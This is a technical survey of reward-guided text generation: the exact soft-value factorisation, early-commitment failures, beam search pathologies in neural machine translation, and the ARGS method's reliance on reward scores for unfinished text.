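# Early commitment in stepwise reward-guided text generation and its costs for alignment

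## How a reward steers a response as it is written

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the prompt and the response so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the response, then the process repeats. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens.

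Reward-guided text generation adds a score to this loop. The score is a number, usually the output of a second model, that rates how helpful or harmless a piece of text is, or how likely it is to end in a correct answer. It can be applied to finished responses, or earlier, to shift the odds of the next token or choose among several candidate sentences. Applying it earlier is called stepwise guidance. Either way, the weights of the language model, called the base model, don't change. This is much of the appeal, because retraining a large model on human preferences costs far more than training a smaller scorer and running it alongside. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, recommends such training-free strategies where fine-tuning is infeasible or too expensive.

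People judge whole responses, but stepwise guidance has to act on a prefix, the part of the response written so far. A prefix can score well even if no good ending can follow it, and the procedure may be unable to undo it after moving on.

### From pairs of responses to a target distribution

Preference data usually come as pairs. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt $x$ and mark one, $y_w$, as better than the other, $y_l$. A reward model $r$ then learns to score the winners higher. In the standard recipe, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, set out, training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss

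$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss treats the difference between two responses' scores as the log-odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 4 to about 98%. Because the loss depends only on differences, adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt does not change it. The comparisons cover only finished responses, so the loss does not determine the scores of prefixes. Process reward models (PRMs) instead score the intermediate steps of a response, and are used mainly in mathematical reasoning.

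One could simply look for the response with the highest score. Most work aims at something milder, because a model pushed far from its original behaviour tends to get worse at other things. The usual objective rewards a high average score and charges for KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

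Here $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ is a temperature that sets the price of moving away from it. The problem has an exact solution, the whole-response target:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each complete response keeps its base probability, multiplied by the exponential of its reward. At a high temperature the target stays close to the base model. At a low one it piles up on the best-scoring responses. (Rashid and colleagues let $\beta$ multiply the reward, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a strong reward and in these means a weak one.)

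The formula is hard to use because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. The most common workaround is best-of-N, which generates $N$ complete responses with the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-N never scores unfinished text, so it cannot misjudge a prefix. But it has to generate $N$ full responses to deliver one, and $N$ has to be large if good responses are rare under the base model.

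### Why stepwise guidance can be exact

It is tempting to conclude that anything choosing token by token must be short-sighted. That is wrong, and the reason is a short piece of algebra. Give each prefix $s$ the score

$$F(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average runs over the complete responses that the base model would write from $s$. This is the soft value of the prefix. For a finished response it equals the reward, and for the bare prompt it equals $\beta\log Z(x)$. Now write $sa$ for the prefix $s$ extended by token $a$, and draw each token from

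$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{(F(sa)-F(s))/\beta}.$$

These probabilities sum to one. Averaging over all completions of $s$ is the same as averaging first over the completions of each $sa$ and then over $a$, so the weights $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{F(sa)/\beta}$ add up to $e^{F(s)/\beta}$. Multiplying the rule over every step of a response gives exactly the whole-response target, because the base probabilities multiply to $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and the intermediate soft values in the exponent cancel, leaving $(r(x,y)-F(x))/\beta$. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the same factorisation to build a token-level training objective, and Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, derive it from the sum and product rules of probability.

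A procedure that picks one token at a time and never goes back can sample exactly from a distribution over complete responses, because the prefix score already contains everything about the future that each choice requires. It can also be much faster than working with whole responses. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares two exact methods. The first generates full responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Its running time grows with the largest ratio between target and base probability over whole responses. The second accepts or rejects one piece at a time, using the exact prefix scores, and its running time grows with the length times the largest such ratio at a single step. For example, if the ratio can reach 2 at every step, the whole-response ratio can reach 2 to the power of the number of steps.

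$F(s)$ is an average over a vast number of completions, and computing it is typically intractable too, as Rohatgi and colleagues note. Practical methods therefore use a substitute. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the generic rule, which multiplies the base probability of each candidate token by $\exp(w\,r(x,y_{1:t}))$, where $r(x,y_{1:t})$ is a score for the prefix ending in that token and $w$ is a weight. This rule has the same form as the exact one, but its accuracy depends on how closely the exponent tracks the soft value, and even small errors in the exponent can build up over many steps.

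A program can compute a weight for every token in the vocabulary, but it can't list every possible sentence, so guiding larger pieces of text requires a further approximation. For whole reasoning steps, *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes soft best-of-N, which draws $N$ candidate steps from the base model and then picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Ordinary "hard" best-of-N always picks the candidate with the highest reward.

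The exactness also requires that appending a token lead to one known prefix, which is true of plain text but can fail when the model calls external tools with random outputs. Zhang gives a minimal case where the model has only one possible action and a fair coin then sets the reward to 0 or 1, so no policy can average more than 1/2. The formula for the whole-response target nevertheless raises the probability of a reward of 1 to 73% at temperature 1, because it reweights the coin as if the model controlled it.

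### Three values for one prefix

The soft value is one of three natural measures of how good a prefix is. The expected value is the average reward of the completions that the base model would write from the prefix. The best-completion value is the highest reward that any completion can reach. The soft value always lies between these two, and Cohen and colleagues show that it moves towards the expected value as the temperature rises and towards the best-completion value as it falls to zero.

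The expected value is the easiest to learn. One lets the base model finish many prefixes, scores the results and fits a model to the scores. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues trained such a prefix scorer in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). They proved that the optimal policy for an objective defined one token at a time samples tokens in proportion to $\pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V(sa)}$, where $V$ is the expected value and $\lambda$ is a strength setting. They noted that this objective is more restrictive than the whole-response one. *Q♯* (2025), a paper on training value functions to guide language models, calls guidance by the base model's expected value "not principled" for the KL-regularised problem and warns of both lower reward and a large KL divergence.

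When the reward is pass or fail, the expected value and the soft value rank prefixes identically, because the expected value is the probability of passing and the soft value increases with that probability. The two values still give different odds when a procedure samples. With graded rewards, they can also rank prefixes differently, because two prefixes can have similar average rewards but very different spreads.

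### Two openings

Suppose a response consists of an opening and an ending, and the base model picks opening A or B with equal probability. After A, the response earns a reward of 6 or 4 with equal probability. After B, it earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8. A scorer for partial responses, given only the opening, assigns 0.8 to A and 0.5 to B. The temperature is 1.

| Score for the opening | A | B | Higher |
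|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-response score | 0.8 | 0.5 | A |
| Expected value | 5 | 3.6 | A |
| Soft value | 5.43 | 8.39 | B |
| Best-completion value | 6 | 10 | B |

The soft value of A is $\log(0.5e^6+0.5e^4)$ and that of B is $\log(0.2e^{10}+0.8e^2)$. The term $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, so even after multiplication by 0.2 it is much larger than the other terms. The whole-response target therefore puts about 95% of its probability on B, nearly all of it on the response worth 10, and its average reward is 9.78, compared with 4.3 for the base model.

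The expected values here are exactly right, and A's is still higher. The scorer correctly accounts for what the base model would do next, but it compares the openings as if nobody will steer the ending.

Sampling with expected values in the exponent, and with the true reward at the last step, picks A about 80% of the time and averages a reward of 6.60. Zhang's analysis explains the size of the gap. Rescaling the probabilities at each prefix to add up to one means dividing by a normalising factor, so guidance by expected value divides each response's weight by the product of the factors along its path. This changes the relative odds of the responses unless the product is the same for all of them. The factor is 1.5 after A and 120 after B, so using expected values cuts the odds of B against A by a factor of 78. It also worsens the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, which is the objection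 raised in *Q♯*. This procedure has a divergence of 0.77 from the base model, while the whole-response target at temperature 2.5 averages a higher reward, 7.53, with a smaller divergence, 0.67.

The right opening depends on the temperature. Above a temperature of about 4.4, where departures from the base model are heavily penalized, A has a higher soft value than B, so a choice can be called "short-sighted" only relative to a stated target.

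B is the right opening only if the steering continues. Choosing B and then letting the base model finish unguided gives an average reward of $0.2\times10+0.8\times2=3.6$, less than A would have given and less than the 4.3 from no guidance. The exact rule avoids this by also steering the ending, where it raises the chance of the response worth 10 from 20% to 99.9%.

Best-of-N uses no prefix scores in the example. One response in ten from the base model is worth 10, so the chance that at least one of $N$ responses is worth 10 is $1-0.9^N$. The average best reward is 6.97 with four responses and 9.26 with sixteen. A stepwise version draws the same number of openings, keeps the one with the highest expected value, then draws that many endings and keeps the best. It keeps B only when every opening it drew was B, so drawing more candidates makes it less likely to reach the response worth 10. With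 four candidates per step, it keeps B one time in sixteen and the average reward is 5.93. With sixteen, it practically always keeps A and the reward stays at 6.

Real tasks are often easier than this example, which is built to go wrong. Mudgal and colleagues tested this kind of blockwise selection, drawing $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each and keeping the one with the highest prefix score. It matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates. It also shortens the wait, because a reader can see the first block after $M$ tokens, whereas best-of-N shows nothing until all its responses are complete. Selecting at every block lets good choices accumulate across a response, provided that the prefix scores rank the continuations in roughly the right order.

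The same reversal can occur without a reward model. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) aimed to make a model favour its own most probable responses by squaring the probability of each complete sequence, which in the terms used above is a whole-response target with log-probability as the reward. The common shortcut, low-temperature sampling, squares the next-token probabilities at each step. In their example, opening "a" leads to one sequence with probability 0.40, and opening "b" leads to two with probability 0.25 each. Squaring whole sequences favours "a", with a weight of $0.40^2=0.16$ against $0.25^2+0.25^2=0.125$ for "b". Squaring step by step favours "b", with a weight of $0.50^2=0.25$ against 0.16 for "a". (The printed probabilities add up to 0.9, which does not affect the comparison.) A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), attributes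 the difference to normalisation, because low-temperature sampling normalises separately at each token, while the other method normalises once over complete sequences.

Methods that extend several unfinished responses in parallel and reweight them as they grow can have the same problem. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish prefix weights that use only the probabilities and rewards collected so far from weights that also include the average effect of future rewards. Only the second kind gives each prefix its correct share of the final target. In the two-opening example, where all the reward arrives at the end, the prefix-only weights of A and B are equal, and the future terms they omit are 229 for A and 4,411 for B. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls the forward-looking weights twist functions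 and likens their future term to a soft value.

### Commitment

An inaccurate score does lasting damage only if the procedure cannot reverse the choice based on it. A procedure commits to a piece of text when it can no longer replace it. Ordinary token sampling commits at every token. Blockwise selection commits at the end of each block, and best-of-N commits only once, after all the responses are finished. Beam search, which extends a fixed number of prefixes in parallel, commits to an opening when it discards the last prefix with a different opening.

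*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the effects of early commitment. The researchers had a language model, by default the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, answer questions by moving link by link through a graph of facts that was certain to contain a valid path. They then marked "myopic traps", moves with the best immediate score that lead into bad regions of the graph. Beam search and picking the top-scoring move at each step both fell into these traps at a high rate on the first move. Simulating a few moves ahead avoided most of them. All the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a trap. Most of the damage therefore came from the first choice, at least in this setting, where the agent knows exactly where each move leads.

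They also prove that for any score that ranks one action above another, some environment exists in which following the score earns nothing while the best path earns an arbitrarily large reward. The two-opening example shows why, since replacing the 10 with 1,000 need not change the partial-response scores of 0.8 and 0.5. The theorem is consistent with the exact factorisation because it does not require the score to reflect future reward, as the soft value does. It is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often real prompts behave this way.

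Most obviously, a bad commitment lowers the reward for the whole response. After opening A, no continuation can raise the reward above 6.

Alignment can also be confined to the opening of a response. This happens if guidance stops after choosing B. The target favours B as the first piece, but four in five of the completions that follow are still worth only 2. Such a response would pass an evaluation of openings alone. The corresponding safety worry is a response that begins as a well-behaved model's would and then continues as the base model's would.

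A loss of diversity is easier to overlook because it can't be seen in a single response. Cohen and colleagues note that, for pass-or-fail rewards, the whole-response target at low temperature keeps the passing responses in roughly the proportions in which the base model writes them. A procedure that always takes the top-scoring opening loses every good response that starts differently. Methods that maintain a population of drafts have a similar problem when they replace low-weight drafts with copies of high-weight ones. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues say this step can reduce the variety among the remaining drafts.

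Stepwise guidance can also waste computation, although it looks less wasteful than best-of-N, which discards all but one of its responses by design. When an opening has no good ending, extending, scoring and comparing its continuations achieves very little, and the waste grows with the length of text written before the mistake becomes clear.

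## Beam search in machine translation

Beam search dates from 1970s speech recognition systems, and by the mid-2010s nearly every neural translation system used it. It uses no reward model and scores a prefix by its log-probability, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The search looks for the complete translation with the highest total. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers identified the problems caused by discarding prefixes too early and those that arise when the search avoids doing so.

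### The procedure

Beam search keeps a list of at most $k$ prefixes, where $k$ is the beam width. At each step it extends every unfinished prefix by every token in the vocabulary, adds the new token's log-probability to the prefix's score, keeps the $k$ highest-scoring results and permanently discards the rest. A stop token ends a translation. Finished translations stay on the list without being extended, and the search returns the top entry once that entry is finished. Each further token lowers a prefix's score, so no unfinished prefix could overtake it. With a width of one, beam search is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes a common variant that stops as soon as $k$ translations have finished and discards all the unfinished ones.

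Suppose a system has to translate "Guten Appetit", which Germans say before a meal. Its first-token probabilities are 0.33 for "Good", 0.25 for "Have", 0.22 for "Enjoy" and 0.20 for the stop token. With a beam width of two, the search keeps "Good" and "Have". The best extensions at the second step are "Good appetite", with $0.33\times0.5=0.165$, and "Have a", with $0.25\times0.6=0.15$. At the third step, the stop token follows "Good appetite" with probability 0.9, for a total of 0.149, while "Have a good" and "Have a nice" each have a total of 0.075. The search returns "Good appetite", a word-for-word translation that English speakers don't use.

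"Enjoy" would have led to "Enjoy your meal". The three remaining tokens, counting the stop token, each have a probability of 0.9, so the full translation has probability $0.22\times0.9^3=0.160$. The search dropped "Enjoy" at the first step because it compared the openings only by their probability so far. A beam width of three keeps "Enjoy" and finds the better translation.

### Wider beams, worse translations

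In the statistical systems that preceded neural ones, widening the beam typically improved translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this held for the University of Edinburgh's 2016 neural systems in eight language pairs. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by the word sequences it shares with a human reference. In almost all cases, quality peaked at some beam width and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. The main cause of the decline was that wider beams produced shorter translations.

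The decline can be extreme. In Murray and Chiang's *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam of a Russian–English system from 10 to 1,000 lowered its score by more than 20 BLEU points. The outputs had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% were empty. Stahlberg's review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives a milder example, in which greedy decoding produces a German sentence saying that a woman's husband is a former Tory councillor. A wide beam leaves out the party because the shorter sentence has a higher probability. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) gave the phenomenon its usual name.

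### Search errors and model errors

A search error occurs when the decoder misses the highest-scoring sequence, and a model error occurs when that sequence is a bad translation. Telling them apart requires knowing the highest-scoring sequence, which seems infeasible because there are too many possible translations to score each one.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that is guaranteed to find the translation the model scores highest. Every extra token lowers the log-probability, so a prefix that already scores below some complete translation can never lead to the best one. They set the initial threshold to the score of beam search's output, explored prefixes depth-first, discarded any that scored below the threshold, and raised it whenever they found a better complete translation. The search is too slow for everyday use, but they ran it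 on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences with a search error | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model assigned its highest probability to an empty translation for more than half of the sentences, including almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully tuned model still did so for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search had avoided these empty outputs by failing to find the most probable translation. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed that translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

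The same thing happens with "Guten Appetit" at a width of four. The search keeps the stop token from the first step, so it returns the empty translation, which has the highest probability. As the width grows from two to three to four, the probability of the output rises from 0.149 to 0.160 to 0.200, while the translation goes from clumsy to good to useless. A width of three gives the best translation only because of a search error, in which the search misses the more probable empty translation.

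### Why the most probable sequence can be bad

Part of the reason is that each token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a translation becomes less probable as it gets longer. Training should offset this by making an early stop improbable, but the probability of stopping early has to be extremely low, because a long sentence has a huge number of valid translations and each gets only a small share of the total probability.

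Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, work this out for slightly contaminated training data. Suppose $N$ good outputs are equally likely, but ten bad ones replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples. A good output is the most probable one only if $(1-\epsilon)/N > \epsilon/10$. With 20 valid translations, up to a third of the data can be noise. With $2^{100}$ valid outputs, which they suggest for a scientific abstract, $\epsilon$ has to be below $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one example in a trillion is then noise, a model that has learned the data perfectly will almost never produce a bad output when sampling, yet its most probable output will be bad. Better training alone therefore may not remove the problem. By the same argument, the problem should be small when there are few valid outputs. This fits the results of *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*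 (2021), which found no decline with wider beams in producing inflected forms of words.

Empty outputs are one case of a broader pattern. In *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, Cohen and Beck (2019) found that wide beams in translation, image captioning and summarisation disproportionately returned sequences with a very improbable early token followed by much more probable ones. These sequences tended to get worse evaluation scores than less probable sequences without the pattern.

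*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) traced part of the decline to training examples whose "translation" was just a copy of the source sentence. The first copied word is improbable, but once copying is under way, each further copied word has a probability close to 1. If the first token has probability 0.001 and the next nineteen have 0.99 each, the copy has a probability of about $8\times10^{-4}$, roughly twenty times that of an ordinary twenty-token translation at 0.6 per token (about $4\times10^{-5}$). A wide beam can keep the copy long enough for the later words to make up for the first, whereas a narrow beam discards it at the first word.

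In the two-opening example, the search had to wait for the ending to pick opening B. A wide beam in machine translation also waits for the ending, but here the ending should not be ranked first, even though its high probability is justified.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. It gives "Enjoy your meal" a score of −0.46, against −0.64 for "Good appetite" and −1.61 for the empty translation. In Koehn and Knowles's tests, it raised the best quality in five of the eight language pairs and moved the best beam width to between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, but quality still fell at larger widths. Stahlberg and Byrne combined it with exact search on the 48% of sentences where this was computationally feasible. The translations had about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam of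 10 without normalisation. So the model's probabilities have faults besides the bias towards short outputs.

Murray and Chiang instead added a fixed bonus per word and tuned its size. At a beam width of 1,000, this recovered 22.0 BLEU points, which brought the system within one point of its best corrected result. Cohen and Beck stopped the beam from taking tokens much less probable than the best alternative at the same step, and the decline disappeared. Such a limit would rule out copies and most empty outputs without depending on length.

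Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, turned the problem around and asked which objective a narrow beam does optimise. They write $u_t(y_t)$ for the surprisal of a token, its negative log-probability given everything before it, and consider

$$\max_y\; \log p(y\mid x) - \lambda\sum_t\Big(u_t(y_t)-\min_{y'}u_t(y')\Big)^2.$$

With $\lambda=0$, this is a search for the most probable sequence. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the solution becomes that of greedy decoding, and a version defined over sets of $k$ sequences gives beam search. The penalty is large wherever a sequence includes a token far less probable than the best available one, so when $\lambda$ is large enough, probable later tokens cannot make up for an improbable early one.

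They connect this to uniform information density, the psycholinguistic hypothesis that people prefer sentences whose information is evenly spread. For example, English speakers often say "the family that you cook for" although "that" is optional. This is because without it, "you" would have to signal a new clause as well as carry its own content. In their translation experiments, outputs with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. On an English–French test, the BLEU score of plain beam search fell from 36.42 at a beam width of 5 to 14.66 at 500, while every alternative objective they tested stayed above 35.

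The evidence that evenness itself matters is weaker. The two penalties that measure it most directly, the variance of surprisal and the difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, helped least. The more successful ones also penalize high surprisal itself, so narrow beams may work simply because they avoid very improbable tokens, and the even spread may be a by-product.

### Large language models

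*Salute the Classic* (2024) revisited Koehn and Knowles's challenges with Llama 2 and suggested that the beam search problem may not apply to large language models. But it compared only a beam of 5 with sampling (41.6 BLEU against 39.2 for German–English), and the problem in older systems often began at larger widths. Yoshida and colleagues, however, ran exact search on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Some of the most probable responses that were not empty were also bad, such as repetitions of the prompt.

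Even a narrow beam can reduce accuracy. In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared greedy decoding with a beam of 5 on mathematics problems. For the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, the beam cut accuracy from 85.3% to 58.7% on grade-school problems and from 54.6% to 8.8% on competition problems. For the smaller Qwen-2-1.5B, it raised accuracy on the grade-school set from 48.7% to 56.1%. They attribute the damage to inflated confidence in steps that training had barely covered, which beam search favors. Adding a training term that raises the model's confidence in demonstrated solutions increased a fine-tuned 7B model's beam accuracy on grade-school problems from 54.7% to 87.9%. Their beam search adds up log-probabilities without correcting for length, so length bias may account for some of the loss.

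In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) examined whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct, using several models and benchmarks. Within a dataset, they often were. But among different responses to the same prompt, which are all that beam search compares, probability was a poor guide to correctness, and changing the decoding method to raise it did not reliably improve accuracy.

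In practice, people have kept beams narrow or stopped using beam search. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that widths of 2 to 5 are usually sufficient and that sampling is now more common for open-ended text. Translation researchers have also changed the criterion for choosing an output. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) builds on, draws a set of complete translations and picks the one most similar on average to the others. An empty output is unlikely to be picked because it resembles none of the others. *Unlocking Latent Discourse Translation in LLMs Through Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) treats this method as one of several ways to choose a translation using a quality metric.

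### Replacing probability with a learned reward

If the score is at fault, the same search should work with a better score, and there is direct evidence that it does. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) trained a 7B translation model so that its probabilities tracked estimated translation quality. A beam of 5 did worse than best-of-N with 10 samples before the training, but matched best-of-N with 100 samples afterwards. The best search algorithm also depends on the score. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac et al., 2021) tried many algorithms on several translation metrics, some guided by a learned value function, and found that the best one varied heavily with the metric.

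A learned reward has model errors of its own, and a wider search has more chances to find them. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate how many candidates a noisy scorer can handle. If the correct candidate is better than the others by $\Delta$ and the scores have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is roughly

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

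This gives about 3 candidates when $\Delta=\sigma$ and about 91 when $\Delta=3\sigma$. In their experiments on reasoning questions, widening the beam from 1 to 4 with the model's own confidence as the score left one model's accuracy flat and lowered the other two by 3.9 and 5.4 points. With a process reward model as the score, all three improved. The largest drop is uncertain because the standard errors were 1.3 and 3.4 points.

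The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes a single correct candidate however large the pool. If every new candidate is as likely to be correct as the last, and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with equal spread, choosing the top score from a larger pool can't lower the expected quality. Such random noise only makes the extra candidates less useful. Quality falls only when the errors are systematic, so that the scorer overrates a particular kind of bad text, as log-probability overrates the empty translation.

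Length bias does not carry over to reward-guided generation in the same form. A reward is not a sum of negative terms, so it has no built-in preference for short responses, and a reward model that scores long answers higher would favor longer responses instead. Exact search doesn't carry over either. A prefix's log-probability is an upper limit on the log-probability of any sequence that begins with it, so Stahlberg and Byrne could safely discard prefixes. A reward model's score for a prefix sets no such limit, because the rest of the response can raise or lower the score. This makes it much harder to tell whether a poor response under reward guidance came from a search error or a model error.

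Reward-guided search may also lose the accidental benefit of a narrow beam. Keeping only the few most probable prefixes holds the text close to what the base model would ordinarily generate. Ranking prefixes by reward does not, so the search needs another constraint, such as having the base model propose the candidates or penalizing KL divergence from it.

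## Token-by-token guidance with a reward model trained on whole responses

Beam search in translation scored prefixes with the language model's own probabilities. Reward guidance needs another source of prefix scores, and the simplest option is to reuse a reward model already trained to compare finished responses. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) does this, and most later work on token-by-token guidance either builds on its method or tries to fix it.

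### The ARGS procedure

At each step, the base model computes its next-token probabilities and the procedure keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. It appends each of these candidates to the prefix $s$, runs the reward model on the result, and computes

$$\text{score}(a) = \log \pi_0(a\mid s) + w\,r(x,sa).$$

The greedy version appends the candidate with the highest score and discards the others. A sampling version draws a candidate with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. At a weight of $w=1.5$, a reward higher by 1 offsets a base probability 4.5 times lower. With $w=1/\beta$, the sampling version uses the reward model's output for an unfinished text where the exact rule uses the soft value.

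Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which contains pairs of assistant responses labeled with the one a human preferred. The base model was a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, and the reward model scored the preferred response higher in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With ten candidates per step and a weight of 1.5, the average reward was 19.6% higher than with greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the greedy one for 64.3% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as one from ordinary top-$k$ sampling for 54.3%. These percentages include ties, so ARGS may have been rated worse than top-$k$ sampling about as often as it was rated better.

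Khanov and colleagues also compared ARGS with two ways of retraining the base model, using a second preference dataset and the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that fine-tunes a model to earn a high reward, and DPO fine-tunes it directly on the preference pairs. The average rewards were 5.98 for ARGS, 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. These scores came from the same reward model that guided ARGS. The comparison with PPO is fair because PPO was also trained against that reward model, but DPO never used it and was therefore at a disadvantage.

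As they raised $w$, the average reward rose at first and then fell. Past the peak, following the reward model's scores for prefixes more closely led to finished responses that the same model scored lower, so the fall can't come from a disagreement between two reward models. They suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards.

ARGS needs $k$ reward scores per token, but a small reward model limits the slowdown. With ten candidates and the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT, generation took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding. The method remains a common baseline. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates and a weight of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

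### Why whole-response training leaves prefix scores undetermined

Rashid and colleagues proved in 2024 that a reward model can fit whole-response preferences perfectly and still give any score to a prefix. They split the reward of a response into one contribution per token, so that the score of a prefix is the sum of the contributions so far. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the total. If a three-token response has a reward of 3, the contributions could be 1, 1 and 1, which gives the first two prefixes scores of 1 and 2; 5, −4 and 2, which gives them 5 and 1; or 0, 0 and 3, which gives them 0 and 0. All three have the same training loss, and best-of-N would pick the same response with each.

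In the extreme case, the reward model scores every prefix zero and assigns the whole reward at the last token. Until a candidate would finish the response, all the candidates at a step get the same bonus, so the base model chooses each token without any guidance from the reward.

A reward of zero for every token before the last is harmless in itself. Controlled Decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, also uses such a reward, but it estimates the future reward from each prefix and steers generation by that estimate. ARGS instead steers by the score of the text so far.

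The same gap affects the decision to stop. When the end-of-response token is among the candidates, guidance compares the score of a finished response with the scores of prefixes, but the reward model was trained only on finished responses. Adding the same constant to every finished response's score leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't put those scores on a common scale with prefix scores. Suppose every prefix scores 0 and finished responses score around 3. At a weight of 1.5, guidance then multiplies the odds of stopping by about 90 at every step. If finished responses score around −3 instead, it divides the odds by about 90.

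The theorem shows which prefix scores training permits, and the scores it actually produces may differ. A neural network uses the same weights to score prefixes and whole responses, and the first half of a long response often looks like a short response. Some of what the model has learned about whole responses therefore probably carries over to prefixes.

Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They shortened some pairs to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length, left the rest whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. The reward model's preferences matched theirs on 50% of the pairs at a quarter length, 43% at half, 50% at three quarters and 80% at full length. Each length had at most ten pairs, so this is weak evidence.

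Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured the mismatch on the HH dataset. They cut both responses in each pair to the same length and checked whether the reward model scored the prefix of the preferred response higher. It did in 57% of cases at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. On complete pairs, the HH reward models of Khanov et al. and Mudgal et al. score the preferred response higher 75% and 71% of the time. In practice, then, prefix scores carry some information about which response is preferred, but much less than scores for complete responses.

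Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because five words often reveal little about the rest of a response. Xie and colleagues still set the ideal at 100%. They call a reward model score-consistent if, whenever it scores one response at least as high as another, it also scores each prefix of the first at least as high as the prefix of the same length from the second. They prove that guidance by such a model can reach the best response.

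The two-opening example shows that this requirement is too strict. The response worth 10 begins with B and is worth more than any response that begins with A, so B must score at least as high as A. But the response worth 4 begins with A and is worth more than the one worth 2, which begins with B, so A must score at least as high as B. Both conditions hold only if A and B tie, which gives no guidance for choosing between them. A useful prefix score must summarise the many responses that could follow, and the repairs differ in how they do this.

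### Training on prefixes

Rashid and colleagues' own fix, PARGS, trains the reward model directly on prefixes. They assume that people who preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$ would also prefer the first $i$ tokens of $y_w$ to the first $i$ tokens of $y_l$, and they apply the usual Bradley-Terry loss to the shortened pair, so no annotator has to judge unfinished text. A random sample of prefixes about 1.5 times the size of the original dataset was enough to get most of the benefit.

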